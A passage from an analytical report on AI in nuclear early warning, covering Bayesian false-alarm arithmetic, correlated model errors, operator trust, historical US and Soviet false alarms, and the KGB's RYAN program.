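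A government could reply that its pledge covers the use of information from any system. That is a reasonable reading of the 2022 promise on "all actions critical to informing" a decision. But to honor the pledge on that reading, officials would have to trace every shared tool whose output might reach the president, then either slow those tools down for human checks or keep their output out of nuclear warning. Conventional commanders would resist the delay, and excluding the output would give up some of the benefit of connecting the networks.

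The workshop participants also warned that the military might gradually use AI models for purposes their designers never intended, because using them had become normal. Where systems are shared, a routine software update could bring AI into nuclear warning without any official deciding to put it there.

### Russia, China and the other nuclear powers

There is too little public evidence about the other nuclear powers to make a similar table for them. Cotton said in 2024 that US adversaries were advancing their AI and that the United States was ahead of them, but he gave no example from nuclear warning. He was also arguing for continued investment in his own command's technology.

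Two academic experts spoke about China at the workshop, and the Federation of American Scientists acknowledged that there was little public information. The prevailing view was that the Chinese military is moving toward AI-enabled warfare under an increasingly centralized command. Participants suggested that China may want AI in nuclear command because it fears that American AI will find its mobile missile launchers. China could use its own AI to track the searchers and hide the launchers from them. Saltini and colleagues add that China can adopt new technology quickly because it has less Cold War equipment to replace. These arguments concern why China might adopt AI and how easily it could, and they include no example of a system in use.

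There is even less evidence that Russia uses AI in nuclear warning and advice. Saltini and colleagues describe a vast Cold War network that, much like the American one, needs modernization. Russia could add AI as it modernizes the network, but the need for modernization is not evidence that it has done so. They also describe India's and Pakistan's systems but identify no AI in them. Britain and France do not disclose in their pledges whether their systems contain AI, and Israel and North Korea have made no pledge.

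This secrecy is also dangerous. The workshop participants thought that the United States and China each assume the other is bringing AI into nuclear command. They warned that a government might imagine that a rival had connected its early warning system directly to automatic launch. In a crisis, it might act on that belief even if the rival's warning system used no machine learning.

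## How an error in warning reaches the launch decision

How much a government should worry about its own alarms depends on what it already believes about its rival. A short probability calculation makes this precise and helps to separate checks that reduce the danger from checks that only appear to. The numbers in these calculations are illustrative, because nobody outside government knows the real error rates, and even insiders have little evidence. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, the abstract of a study published by Stanford University, warns that such estimates may be "fuzzy" because the evidence behind them is thin.

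### How likely an alarm is to be real

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, uses three numbers to calculate the chance that an alarm is real. The prior, *p*, is the chance of an attack before anyone looks at the sensors. The hit rate, *h*, is the chance that a real attack sets off the alarm. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that the alarm goes off when there is no attack.

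Chance that the alarm is real = (*p* × *h*) / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose each number refers to a single hour. In calm times the prior probability of an attack is one in a million, the hit rate is 0.99, and the false-alarm rate is one in 100,000. Over a billion such hours, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 990 of about 10,990 alarms, or 9%, would be real, even though the system would raise a false alarm only about once every eleven years.

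Real systems have done worse than this. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses US records from 1977 to 1983 that show between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year. Crews dismissed nearly all of them. At most two a year led to a conference to assess the threat, and the average was slightly less than one a year, or roughly one every 10,000 hours. At that rate, the chance that an alarm in a calm period is real falls to about 1%.

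The same alarm from the same sensors is much more credible in a crisis. If the prior probability of an attack is one in a thousand, the chance that the alarm is real is about 99%. This is why RAND treats the level of US-Russian tension as an underlying factor in all three accidental-launch scenarios it examines.

A mistake in strategic warning can therefore cause harm later, by making a false alarm from another source more believable. If analysts or their software wrongly conclude that an enemy is preparing to attack, and so raise the prior probability of an attack from one in a million to one in a thousand, the next false alarm will seem 99% likely to be real when it should seem 9% likely. The Soviet RYAN program, which used a computer to score the likelihood of an American attack, could have raised the prior in this way.

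The 99% also depends on the false-alarm rate staying the same in a crisis. If jamming, exercises and conventional missile fire raised that rate a hundredfold, the chance that the alarm was real would fall to about 50%. Governments might also demand less evidence in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia want both satellites and radars to report an attack in calm periods but would act on either alone in a crisis. They acknowledge that analysts disagree about whether either country works this way.

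### A second sensor that repeats the mistake

Dual phenomenology is a powerful safeguard because each independent alarm multiplies the odds that an attack is under way. In the example, one alarm raises those odds by a factor of 99,000, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. An alarm from a second sensor with the same error rates raises them by another factor of 99,000 if the sensors are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one does not make a false alarm on the other more likely.

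Now suppose that the satellite and radar data both pass through one machine-learning model, and that when the model mistakes harmless satellite data for an attack, it has a 50% chance of making the same mistake with the radar data. Two false alarms would then coincide once in 200,000 hours instead of once in ten billion.

| Sensors reporting an attack | Chance it is real in calm times | Chance it is real in a crisis |
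|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 99% |
| Two, independent | 99.99% | 99.99999% |
| Two, with a shared model that repeats half of the false alarms | 16% | 99.5% |

The crew's screen would look the same in the last two cases, with two sensors reporting an attack. In calm times, a president who assumed the sensors were independent would think an attack almost certain when there was a five-in-six chance that none was happening. In a crisis the shared model seems harmless, but only because the estimate already rests mostly on the prior probability of an attack, and if that prior is wrong, the second sensor can no longer correct it.

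Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary, wrote in 1987 that redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they shared a way of failing, according to slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018). One such failure had already occurred in November 1979, when a training tape fed simulated attack data into an American warning computer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged that attack to be real, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. He points out that somebody had to look outside the sensor data to find the mistake.

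Sensor fusion can also hide the loss of independence. Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes Chinese research that uses machine learning to merge measurements from many sensors into a single assessment. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working if one fails. But an officer who receives only the merged assessment may be unable to tell whether two sensors agreed or one dominated the result. Richter and Tom think China is probably not making dual phenomenology a priority, although they caution that outsiders cannot judge this with high confidence. They would see separate assessments for each type of sensor as a sign that China was making it a priority.

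A possible remedy is to duplicate the software as well as the sensors. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, raise the idea of a "dual algorithm" rule, which would require agreement between two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. That would be better than one shared model, but studies of language models suggest that separately built systems can still make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

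Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors matched more closely among more accurate models and among those that share a developer or a base design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as capability rose, and that switching to a different architecture might not be enough to prevent it. The size of the effect varies a lot, and the correlation was only about 0.25 among 15 models that judged the same factual claims in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). None of these models was classifying missile launches, so their correlations cannot simply be put into the formula. But a government that relied on two algorithms would have to measure how often they failed together, and it would need a great many trials to show that they almost never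 did.

### When people trust a better system more

An improvement in warning software can be lost if crews stop questioning its alarms. The number of false warnings they pass up the chain is the number of false alarms multiplied by the share they accept. Suppose an old system produces 100 false alarms and crews accept 10% of them, so ten go up the chain. A new system produces only ten, but crews trust it more and accept 90%, so nine go up the chain. A 90% cut in false alarms has then reduced the false warnings passed up by only 10%. If crews had accepted only 5% before, the new system would have raised the number from five to nine. These acceptance rates are invented, and only experiments can show how much people's reliance changes.

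Pavel Podvig made this argument about the American and Russian warning systems before anyone proposed machine learning for them. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), he reasoned that the American system probably produced fewer serious false alarms than the Russian one, but that its operators might be less likely to question a false warning that looked credible. The overall chance of a mistaken launch might therefore be higher on the American side. Russian operators had watched their system decay since the Soviet collapse and had learned to distrust it, so Podvig opposed a rapid Western-funded repair. It would raise their confidence immediately, perhaps by more than it improved performance, and leave them no time to learn how the repaired system behaved. Podvig had no measurements of how often either side's crews believed their alarms, so he could describe this risk but couldn't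 estimate its likelihood.

Barrett and colleagues found a similar pattern, at least on the surface. When they cut the rate of false alarms in their model, the risk of war fell by a smaller proportion. But this result comes from their statistical method and is little evidence of how crews behave. They estimated the chance that an alarm would reach the president partly from the number of past alarms that had not. With fewer past alarms, they had less evidence that alarms stop before reaching the president, so their estimate was higher.

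Some extra trust is also justified. If false alarms become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the chance that an alarm in calm times is real rises from 9% to about 50%. Trust becomes a problem when it grows faster than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, says people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. The essay suggests that slightly too much distrust might be a useful hedge in missile warning.

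Warning crews seem unlikely to reach that last stage through experience alone. If a false alarm occurred once every eleven years, most officers would never see one during their posting, and at one every 114 years, almost none would. As the system improves, its operators know less about how it fails, unless they practice with deliberately wrong assessments.

### Steering a choice with true statements

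A president's decision to launch depends on how likely an attack is and on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a president considers launching on a false alarm to be nine times as bad as failing to launch before a real attack lands. That president should launch only if the chance of a real attack is above 90%. If the two mistakes seem equally bad, the threshold falls to 50%. A briefing can therefore make a launch more likely without changing the estimated chance of an attack. For example, a screen might correctly show how many missile silos would be lost by waiting but leave out the submarines that would survive, which would make waiting look worse than it is.

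The wording of an assessment can have the same effect. Depp and Scharre give the example of software trained to recognize a missile being fueled. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information. If it reports "preparing to launch", it adds a conclusion about the enemy's intent that the images may not support. That label may be wrong as well as slanted, and an officer who sees only the label cannot tell.

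Numerical forecasts leave just as much room for framing. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants the Pentagon to use AI to predict how an enemy would respond to American strikes. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines a model estimating China's response to a conventional attack on a naval base on Hainan island. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. A planner could truthfully tell the president either that there is an 88% chance China will not use nuclear weapons or that there is nearly a one-in-eight chance of a nuclear attack on American soil, and the president might well choose differently depending on which version he or she heard.

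Ranking also requires someone to decide what counts as best. Peters would have the model calculate which option was most likely to end a war and which was most likely to provoke full nuclear retaliation. Suppose option A has a 70% chance of ending the war and a 15% chance of provoking retaliation, while option B has a 55% chance and a 5% chance. Option A ranks first for ending the war, but option B ranks first for avoiding retaliation. A designer who chose one of these rankings as the default, perhaps years earlier, would have made part of the president's decision.

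The order in which software lists options matters more when time is short. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to drop them. In a seven-minute deliberation, leaders could lock in on whatever the software lists first, with no time for anyone to argue against it. "Wait for the radars" might be fifth on the list, or missing because the designers counted only strikes as options.

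The same commentary argues that political leaders are too sure of their own judgment to follow a machine's advice blindly. That is plausible, and it is a good reason to doubt that a president would hand over the decision. It is less reassuring when a machine helps prepare the briefing, because a leader who can reject a recommendation may still not know enough to notice missing options or facts. Human staff often slant briefings too, but the leader can at least ask them why.

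### The case for AI in warning

The same arithmetic supports using AI. People and conventional software already make mistakes in nuclear warning, and tired or badly trained officers will keep making them. If a learned model cut false alarms tenfold and crews remained as skeptical as before, they would pass on a tenth as many false warnings, a reduction few other reforms could match.

Catching more real attacks would also help, because the absence of an alarm would be stronger evidence that no attack is under way. In the crisis example, if a system misses one attack in 100, the chance that an attack is under way when no alarm has sounded is about one in 100,000. If it misses one in 1,000, that chance falls to one in a million. A leader who can rely on the system to detect an attack has less reason to strike first out of fear. Depp and Scharre think better detection could lower nuclear risk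 and strengthen deterrence. Podvig doubts that warning systems help much in a crisis, and adds that leaders who believe they can manage a crisis may be more willing to start one.

Speed could be the largest benefit. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarizes the argument that accurate and timely warning would give leaders time to consider a response carefully. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline falls exponentially as the time available increases. If crews need two minutes on average to resolve a false alarm and have four, about 14% will remain unresolved. If they have eight minutes, or if they still have four but software halves the average to one minute, about 2% will.

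Countries can gain time in other ways that don't introduce new software errors. When Barrett and colleagues modeled both countries keeping their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate of the yearly chance of a mistaken launch fell from 0.9% to 0.3%. Their main estimate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.02% to 7%, so the direction of the change deserves more weight than the figures. Lin notes that a country without land-based missiles in silos would not need to launch on warning. The same faulty AI assessment would be much less dangerous there.

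Peters makes a different argument for AI. Nuclear planners already have to guess how an enemy will react, and to use a model they would have to state their assumptions, which it could then vary to show how the outcome changes. Peters would treat the model's output as only one input, and concludes that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But nobody has a record of how China responds to nuclear strikes, so nobody can check whether a 10% estimate should have been 1% or 40%. Testing assumptions is the more defensible use, because it can help even when no single forecast is reliable. For example, a tool might show a president that an alarm is 9% likely to be real in normal times, but 99% likely if the president believes an attack is being prepared. The president would then see that this belief most needed checking.

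Lin considers an AI application less risky if its mistakes do little harm, if similar software already exists commercially, and if people have time to review the output and a known truth to compare it with. The risk is also lower if the rest of the system can run without the AI and if something independent of the AI can limit the damage. Launch detection can be checked against a known truth, since satellites detect real missiles on every shift and crews later learn what they were, but it leaves little time for review. Judging what an enemy intends allows more time but has no reliable truth to check against, and Lin considers such tasks inherently risky for AI. These criteria favor using AI to detect missiles over using it to judge whether those missiles mean war.

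Most of these benefits have not yet been realized. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Intelligence analysis can still affect a nuclear decision, because it helps to set the prior, meaning how likely an attack seems before a warning arrives.

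### When a human check adds safety

An officer's approval is evidence of an attack only if the officer approves real alarms more often than false ones. The calm-time alarm has a 9% chance of being real. If the officer approves 95% of real alarms and 10% of false ones, approval raises that chance to about 48% and rejection lowers it to about half a percent. If the officer approves 90% of both, or rejects 90% of both, the chance stays at 9% whatever the officer decides. An officer who rejects 90% of both would also dismiss nine out of ten real attacks.

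To tell a real alarm from a false one, the officer needs evidence unaffected by the software's mistakes. In Lin's example, every step from sensor data to a high-confidence recommendation is automated, and human control is only nominal because the leader has no other information. Raw infrared data would help if the officer could interpret them, but not if they came from a training tape. A call to the radar site or a separate intelligence report might catch that kind of error.

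The officer also has to know what evidence the software has already used. If a 99% confidence score already reflects the crisis, and the officer then becomes even more certain because of it, the same evidence is counted twice. A safer display would show the strength of the sensor data separately from any judgment about the enemy's intentions.

Evidence is useful only if officers have time to examine it, so they would need some of the minutes that faster software saves. Commanders could easily use those minutes to prepare a faster response instead. Depp and Scharre also consider it unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine passively for hours and then suddenly spot its mistake. An officer who regularly analyzes the data alongside the software is much better prepared to catch an error than one who waits for the software to fail.

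Finally, the officer must have the authority to disagree. Suppose an officer recognizes 90% of false alarms but, fearing the consequences of being wrong, reports only half of those doubts. Then 55% of false alarms go up the chain of command instead of 10%. Officers need to be able to report low confidence without a superior's permission when the software reports high confidence, and their disagreement has to reach the president along with the software's score.

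## False alarms in nuclear warning systems and how people caught them

No false alarm is known to have led to a nuclear launch. In the two best-documented American cases, officers caught the error mainly because they could see sensor data that had not passed through the faulty computer. They might have lost that advantage if a single AI system had combined all the data into one assessment.

| Alarm | Cause | What the screens showed | Time to resolve | What settled it | How far it went |
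|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, November 9, 1979 | Test data on the live system | A mass attack, with over 200 submarine missiles | Under 6 minutes | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Conference of senior officers |
| US, June 3, 1980 | Faulty chip in a communications computer | 2 missiles, then 200, later 2,020 | 32 minutes | No sensor detections, inconsistent numbers | Conference of senior officers |
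| Soviet Union, September 26, 1983 | Probably sunlight reflected off clouds | Five launches, one after another | About 23 minutes | An officer's judgment, then silence from the radars | Possibly the General Staff |
| Russia, January 25, 1995 | A research rocket | One rocket resembling a submarine missile | Minutes | The rocket's path led away from Russia | President Boris Yeltsin |

### Test data on live screens

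In 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulated data somehow reached the regular warning display, causing a false alarm. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats the usual story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that story a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger (1980), reported that tests could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

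NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated. In November, William Odom, a White House military aide, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the false alarm, which is attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. According to Brown, some satellite and radar data went directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars showed no submarine missiles either, although NORAD's display had more than 200 approaching. Odom had described an earlier scare that autumn in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979).

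The false data entered the system after the sensors, which weakens Lin's argument that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have believed the attack. Software with direct satellite and radar feeds would have had the same conflicting data as the officers. Lin's argument would hold for software that took its data only from NORAD's contaminated computer, or for a test that also simulated the raw feeds.

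Brown told President Jimmy Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data passed as real on two consecutive days the following March. On the first day, a radar that was not yet in service reported a simulated target as real, and on the second, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly. Staff recognized both errors at once, but a false attack is much easier to spot during an announced test. Generals were supervising the tests, and every user had received 72 hours' notice of the second one.

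### Random 2s

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In 1980 a chip in the computer that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, according to Hart and Goldwater's Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

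At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Its officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but as a precaution they still ordered bomber crews to start their engines within two minutes. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, reports that Strategic Air Command's screen then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, and that the Pentagon's later showed 200 submarine missiles, then 220 intercontinental ones that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screen showed none of this because it received its data by another route, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending out.

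Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater list three clues: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Yet the alarm lasted half an hour, and the Pentagon's duty officer raised it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. Hart and Goldwater write that the purpose was to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference prompted Pacific Command to send up its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack.

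The false warnings returned on June 6, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. A software fix meant to catch the error failed, and the bomber crews started their engines again. This time the alarm did not escalate to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

NORAD then added a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format to test the lines. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers. In the meantime, NORAD switched to a backup computer that sent all the command posts the same information. This got rid of the random 2s, but it also removed one of the three clues, because an error in the backup would have looked the same everywhere.

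### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a satellite system the Soviet Union had put into service that year reported an American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that checked the system's warnings. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight caused the false alarm. The satellite viewed the US missile fields at a shallow angle to keep reflected sunlight out of its sensors. But near the equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the sensors. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it is consistent with the Soviet Union's apparent decision to begin watching the same fields from a second angle the next year.

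Petrov judged the alarm false, mainly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radar readings could not yet rule out an attack, because real missiles would have taken several more minutes to come into the radars' view.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and at least three higher command centers would also have assessed the alarm. Forden and colleagues think it may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since officers there seem to have been calling him for more information. Soviet forces were also organized mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Under that plan, a satellite alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command to prepare the forces, with no launch until warheads had exploded on Soviet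 soil. The incident is therefore weaker evidence than people often suggest that a human can stop a machine's mistake from causing a nuclear war. Messmer (2025), for example, writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Petrov "saved the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation". He still deserves credit, because he could not have known what his superiors would do if he confirmed the attack. His investigators gave him little credit, and he believed they wanted to make him a scapegoat for the system's flaws.

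His main argument was a guess about American strategy that happened to fit this alarm. It would not have helped in November 1979, when the screens showed a full-scale attack, and it might have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles.

### One rocket in 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the aurora. To Russian radar crews, it looked like a missile from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Russian commanders took it seriously even though it was a single rocket, because Russian planners feared that an enemy might open an attack with one high-altitude nuclear explosion to blind their radars.

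Norway had notified Russia of the rocket launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The alarm reached Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the radar data showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Analysts disagree about whether Russia came close to a nuclear launch, partly because relations with the West were fairly good at the time.

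The radar had correctly detected a rocket, and a second radar would have confirmed it. The crews needed the Norwegian notice, as an AI system would have. A system that automatically checked every detection against announced launches could have helped, provided someone had entered this launch.

### What would survive a single AI assessment

If the officers of 1979 had received only a fused assessment and a confidence score, they could not have compared NORAD's picture with the direct feeds. Good fusion software might have made the comparison itself and flagged the conflict sooner. But it would not have helped in June 1980, because the chip corrupted messages after the computers had finished their analysis. Even if an AI at NORAD had correctly found no attack, the bomber command could still have received a warning of one. Officers therefore need independent evidence even when the software's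 analysis is correct.

The size of an apparent attack is useful evidence only if the display shows how many missiles were detected and when each one appeared. A score of 97% alone would have hidden both the five missiles reported to Petrov and the nonsensical sequence of June 1980. Software could use the same evidence, but only if its designers had given it a model of what a real attack might look like, and they would be guessing about enemy strategy just as Petrov was.

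Knowing a specific weakness in a warning system, such as that a certain chip wrongly writes 2s, is more useful than knowing only that the system has weaknesses. Petrov distrusted new satellites, and an officer could equally distrust a new AI model, but general distrust makes people doubt real alarms as much as false ones. Even when people know the specific weakness, they may act on the warning, as the bomber command did on June 6.

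Officers would still have political context, because they know whether there is a crisis without asking the software. Wright thinks low tension made people skeptical in 1979. But in 1983, Soviet leaders worried that a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer, might be cover for an invasion. By the Bayesian arithmetic, such fears make a false alarm more believable.

Even before AI, a warning system could report a false alarm with high confidence. On October 3, 1979, one of three radars on the US West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom was on the conference call and found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brown and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, but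 held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater identify the object as a rocket body falling out of orbit. The radar had detected a real object, but confidence that it was working was not the same as confidence that an attack was under way, and a single AI score could easily blur the two.

### How close the alarms came to war

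Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly. GAO, Congress's auditor, was more critical. It found in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgments are compatible, because a crisis or a hasty alert is still well short of a launch. Brown told Carter in November 1979 that the system had worked as designed, but by June 1980 he considered the situation "very serious".

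Accounts of the 1979 false alarm differ on basic facts. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces went on higher alert, while Wright says that missile crews went on higher alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown was writing at the time, but he also wanted to reassure Congress and US allies. The Archive and Wright both report that fighters took off and that the president's airborne command post took off without him.

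It is also uncertain how far the alarm traveled. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, recalled Brzezinski saying that he was woken at three in the morning and told that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980, and the hour matches that night's first false display. On both dates, officers at the command posts doubted the data within minutes, but if Gates's account is accurate, Brzezinski heard the alarm before he heard about their doubts.

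Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. Such a coincidence is plausible. On March 15, 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet submarine training launch led to a threat assessment conference because one missile's path initially seemed to threaten the United States. A similar launch on June 3 would have removed the officers' best evidence of a false alarm, which was that the sensors showed nothing.

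### The cases nobody could record

Four false alarms that people caught are weak evidence of how often people would catch one. If crews recognized convincing false alarms only half the time, they would still catch four in a row about one time in 16. The record is also biased, because if one of these alarms had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it.

The record also leaves out many false alarms that people caught. NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers before June 1980, though it thought there were two or three a year. On May 28, 1980, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and a backup command center's showed 9,000. The public did not learn of it for decades. Crews also dismissed a great many routine detections, such as sunlight that looked a little like a launch, but those were much easier to judge correctly than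 a screen full of missiles.

The record includes lesser failures because one person's mistake would not usually be enough to start a war. For example, Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines twice in four days, both times in response to warnings that its own sensor feeds did not support.

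## The Soviet RYAN program and computer estimates of an enemy's intent

Satellites and radars can warn of an attack only after it has begun. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union also wanted strategic warning, weeks or months before any American strike, and it hoped computers would help. The KGB, its main intelligence service, called the effort RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". RYAN is the closest historical precedent for using machine learning to estimate an enemy's intent. It involved a computer model that scored Soviet strength against American strength, and a worldwide search for signs of an attack. Writers often treat the two as one, although there is much better evidence for the search than for the model.

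Yuri Andropov, then the KGB's chairman, told his officers in 1981 that their main objective was "not to miss" an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike, according to speeches from Ukrainian files published by the National Security Archive (2018). The CIA (1997) considers Soviet leaders' memory of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 an influence on RYAN. The leaders also feared that their sensors would give them too little time. By 1983 new satellites had raised the warning of American land-based missiles to about 30 minutes. But the Soviets calculated that the Pershing II missiles due in West Germany would leave Moscow only eight minutes, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015. The Pershing II could not reach Moscow from there, but Warsaw Pact sources had overestimated its range by 700 kilometers.

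### A score for Soviet strength

The board provides the only detailed description of the computer model. The KGB began using the model in 1979, after telling the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model. The model held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor force and currency reserves. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power, and the KGB reportedly sent results to the Politburo once a month.

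| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | American power, a fixed value |
| 70 | Soviet Union safe from a first strike, with a desirable margin |
| 60 | Soviet Union safe from a first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984, after a decline |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the KGB would tell leaders it could not guarantee the country's security |

The score compared Soviet strength with American strength and did not measure what the United States intended. KGB analysts treated Soviet weakness as a warning sign because they assumed that an America with decisive superiority might be tempted to attack. The score could fall because the American economy grew faster than the Soviet one, even if American war plans stayed the same. By 1984 it was 15 points below the supposedly safe level, but the United States had not attacked.

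Every number in the table comes from the board's report. Censors blacked out the report's sources, so readers cannot tell whether the board relied on one informant or several. The censors also blacked out the start of a sentence about the Soviet Union launching a preemptive attack within weeks of its score falling below 40, so the sentence could be a finding, one informant's belief or a rumor. The board found no sign that the military had tied its plans to the score, and it could not determine how much the model influenced the Politburo.

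Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, provided some independent support for the model's existence. He described a large computer model that assigned numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors. But *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a study by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer of files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, notes that he said the model was in the Ministry of Defense.

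Other evidence is hard to reconcile with a working model. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be made. The historian Simon Miles concludes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that RYAN was still little more than a research project that autumn. The published records do not settle the matter, but the board may have been describing an existing model of the strategic balance, while Kryuchkov was talking about a newer system for processing signs of an attack.

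The Stasi files give reason to doubt the popular account of RYAN, which *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) repeats. In that account, some 300 operatives checked 292 indicators and fed the results into a computer meant to calculate whether to strike first. Schaefer and colleagues found plans for computer processing and complaints about software in the files, but no numerical weights for the indicators and no total that would count as a prediction of war.

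Whether Soviet leaders trusted the computer is also uncertain. The board suspected they did, because almost all the leaders had trained as engineers and might have found a numerical score convincing. Miles found many skeptics at lower ranks. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, pointed out that American computers mistook geese for missiles and thought Soviet systems deserved the same suspicion. RYAN is therefore weak evidence that leaders defer to a machine.

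### What officers had to look for

In February 1983 the KGB sent its London station seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to find out where British leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held, and what church leaders and bankers were doing. Gordievsky smuggled the instructions out and published them with the historian Christopher Andrew. They reproduced only the first page in Russian and gave the rest in English translation, so nobody can check the rest against the original. KGB annual reports and East European files support the general picture.

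The KGB's full catalogue survives in the Stasi's copy. In the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), some entries would be alarming in any country, such as crews moving nuclear bombs out of storage and loading them onto aircraft that are not normally on alert. Many others would appear in an ordinary political crisis or a busy week:

- a large number of official cars parked at the White House
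- former presidents arriving in Washington
- officials leaving dinners and balls early, all at once
- government employees working on Sundays
- the president meeting reporters less often

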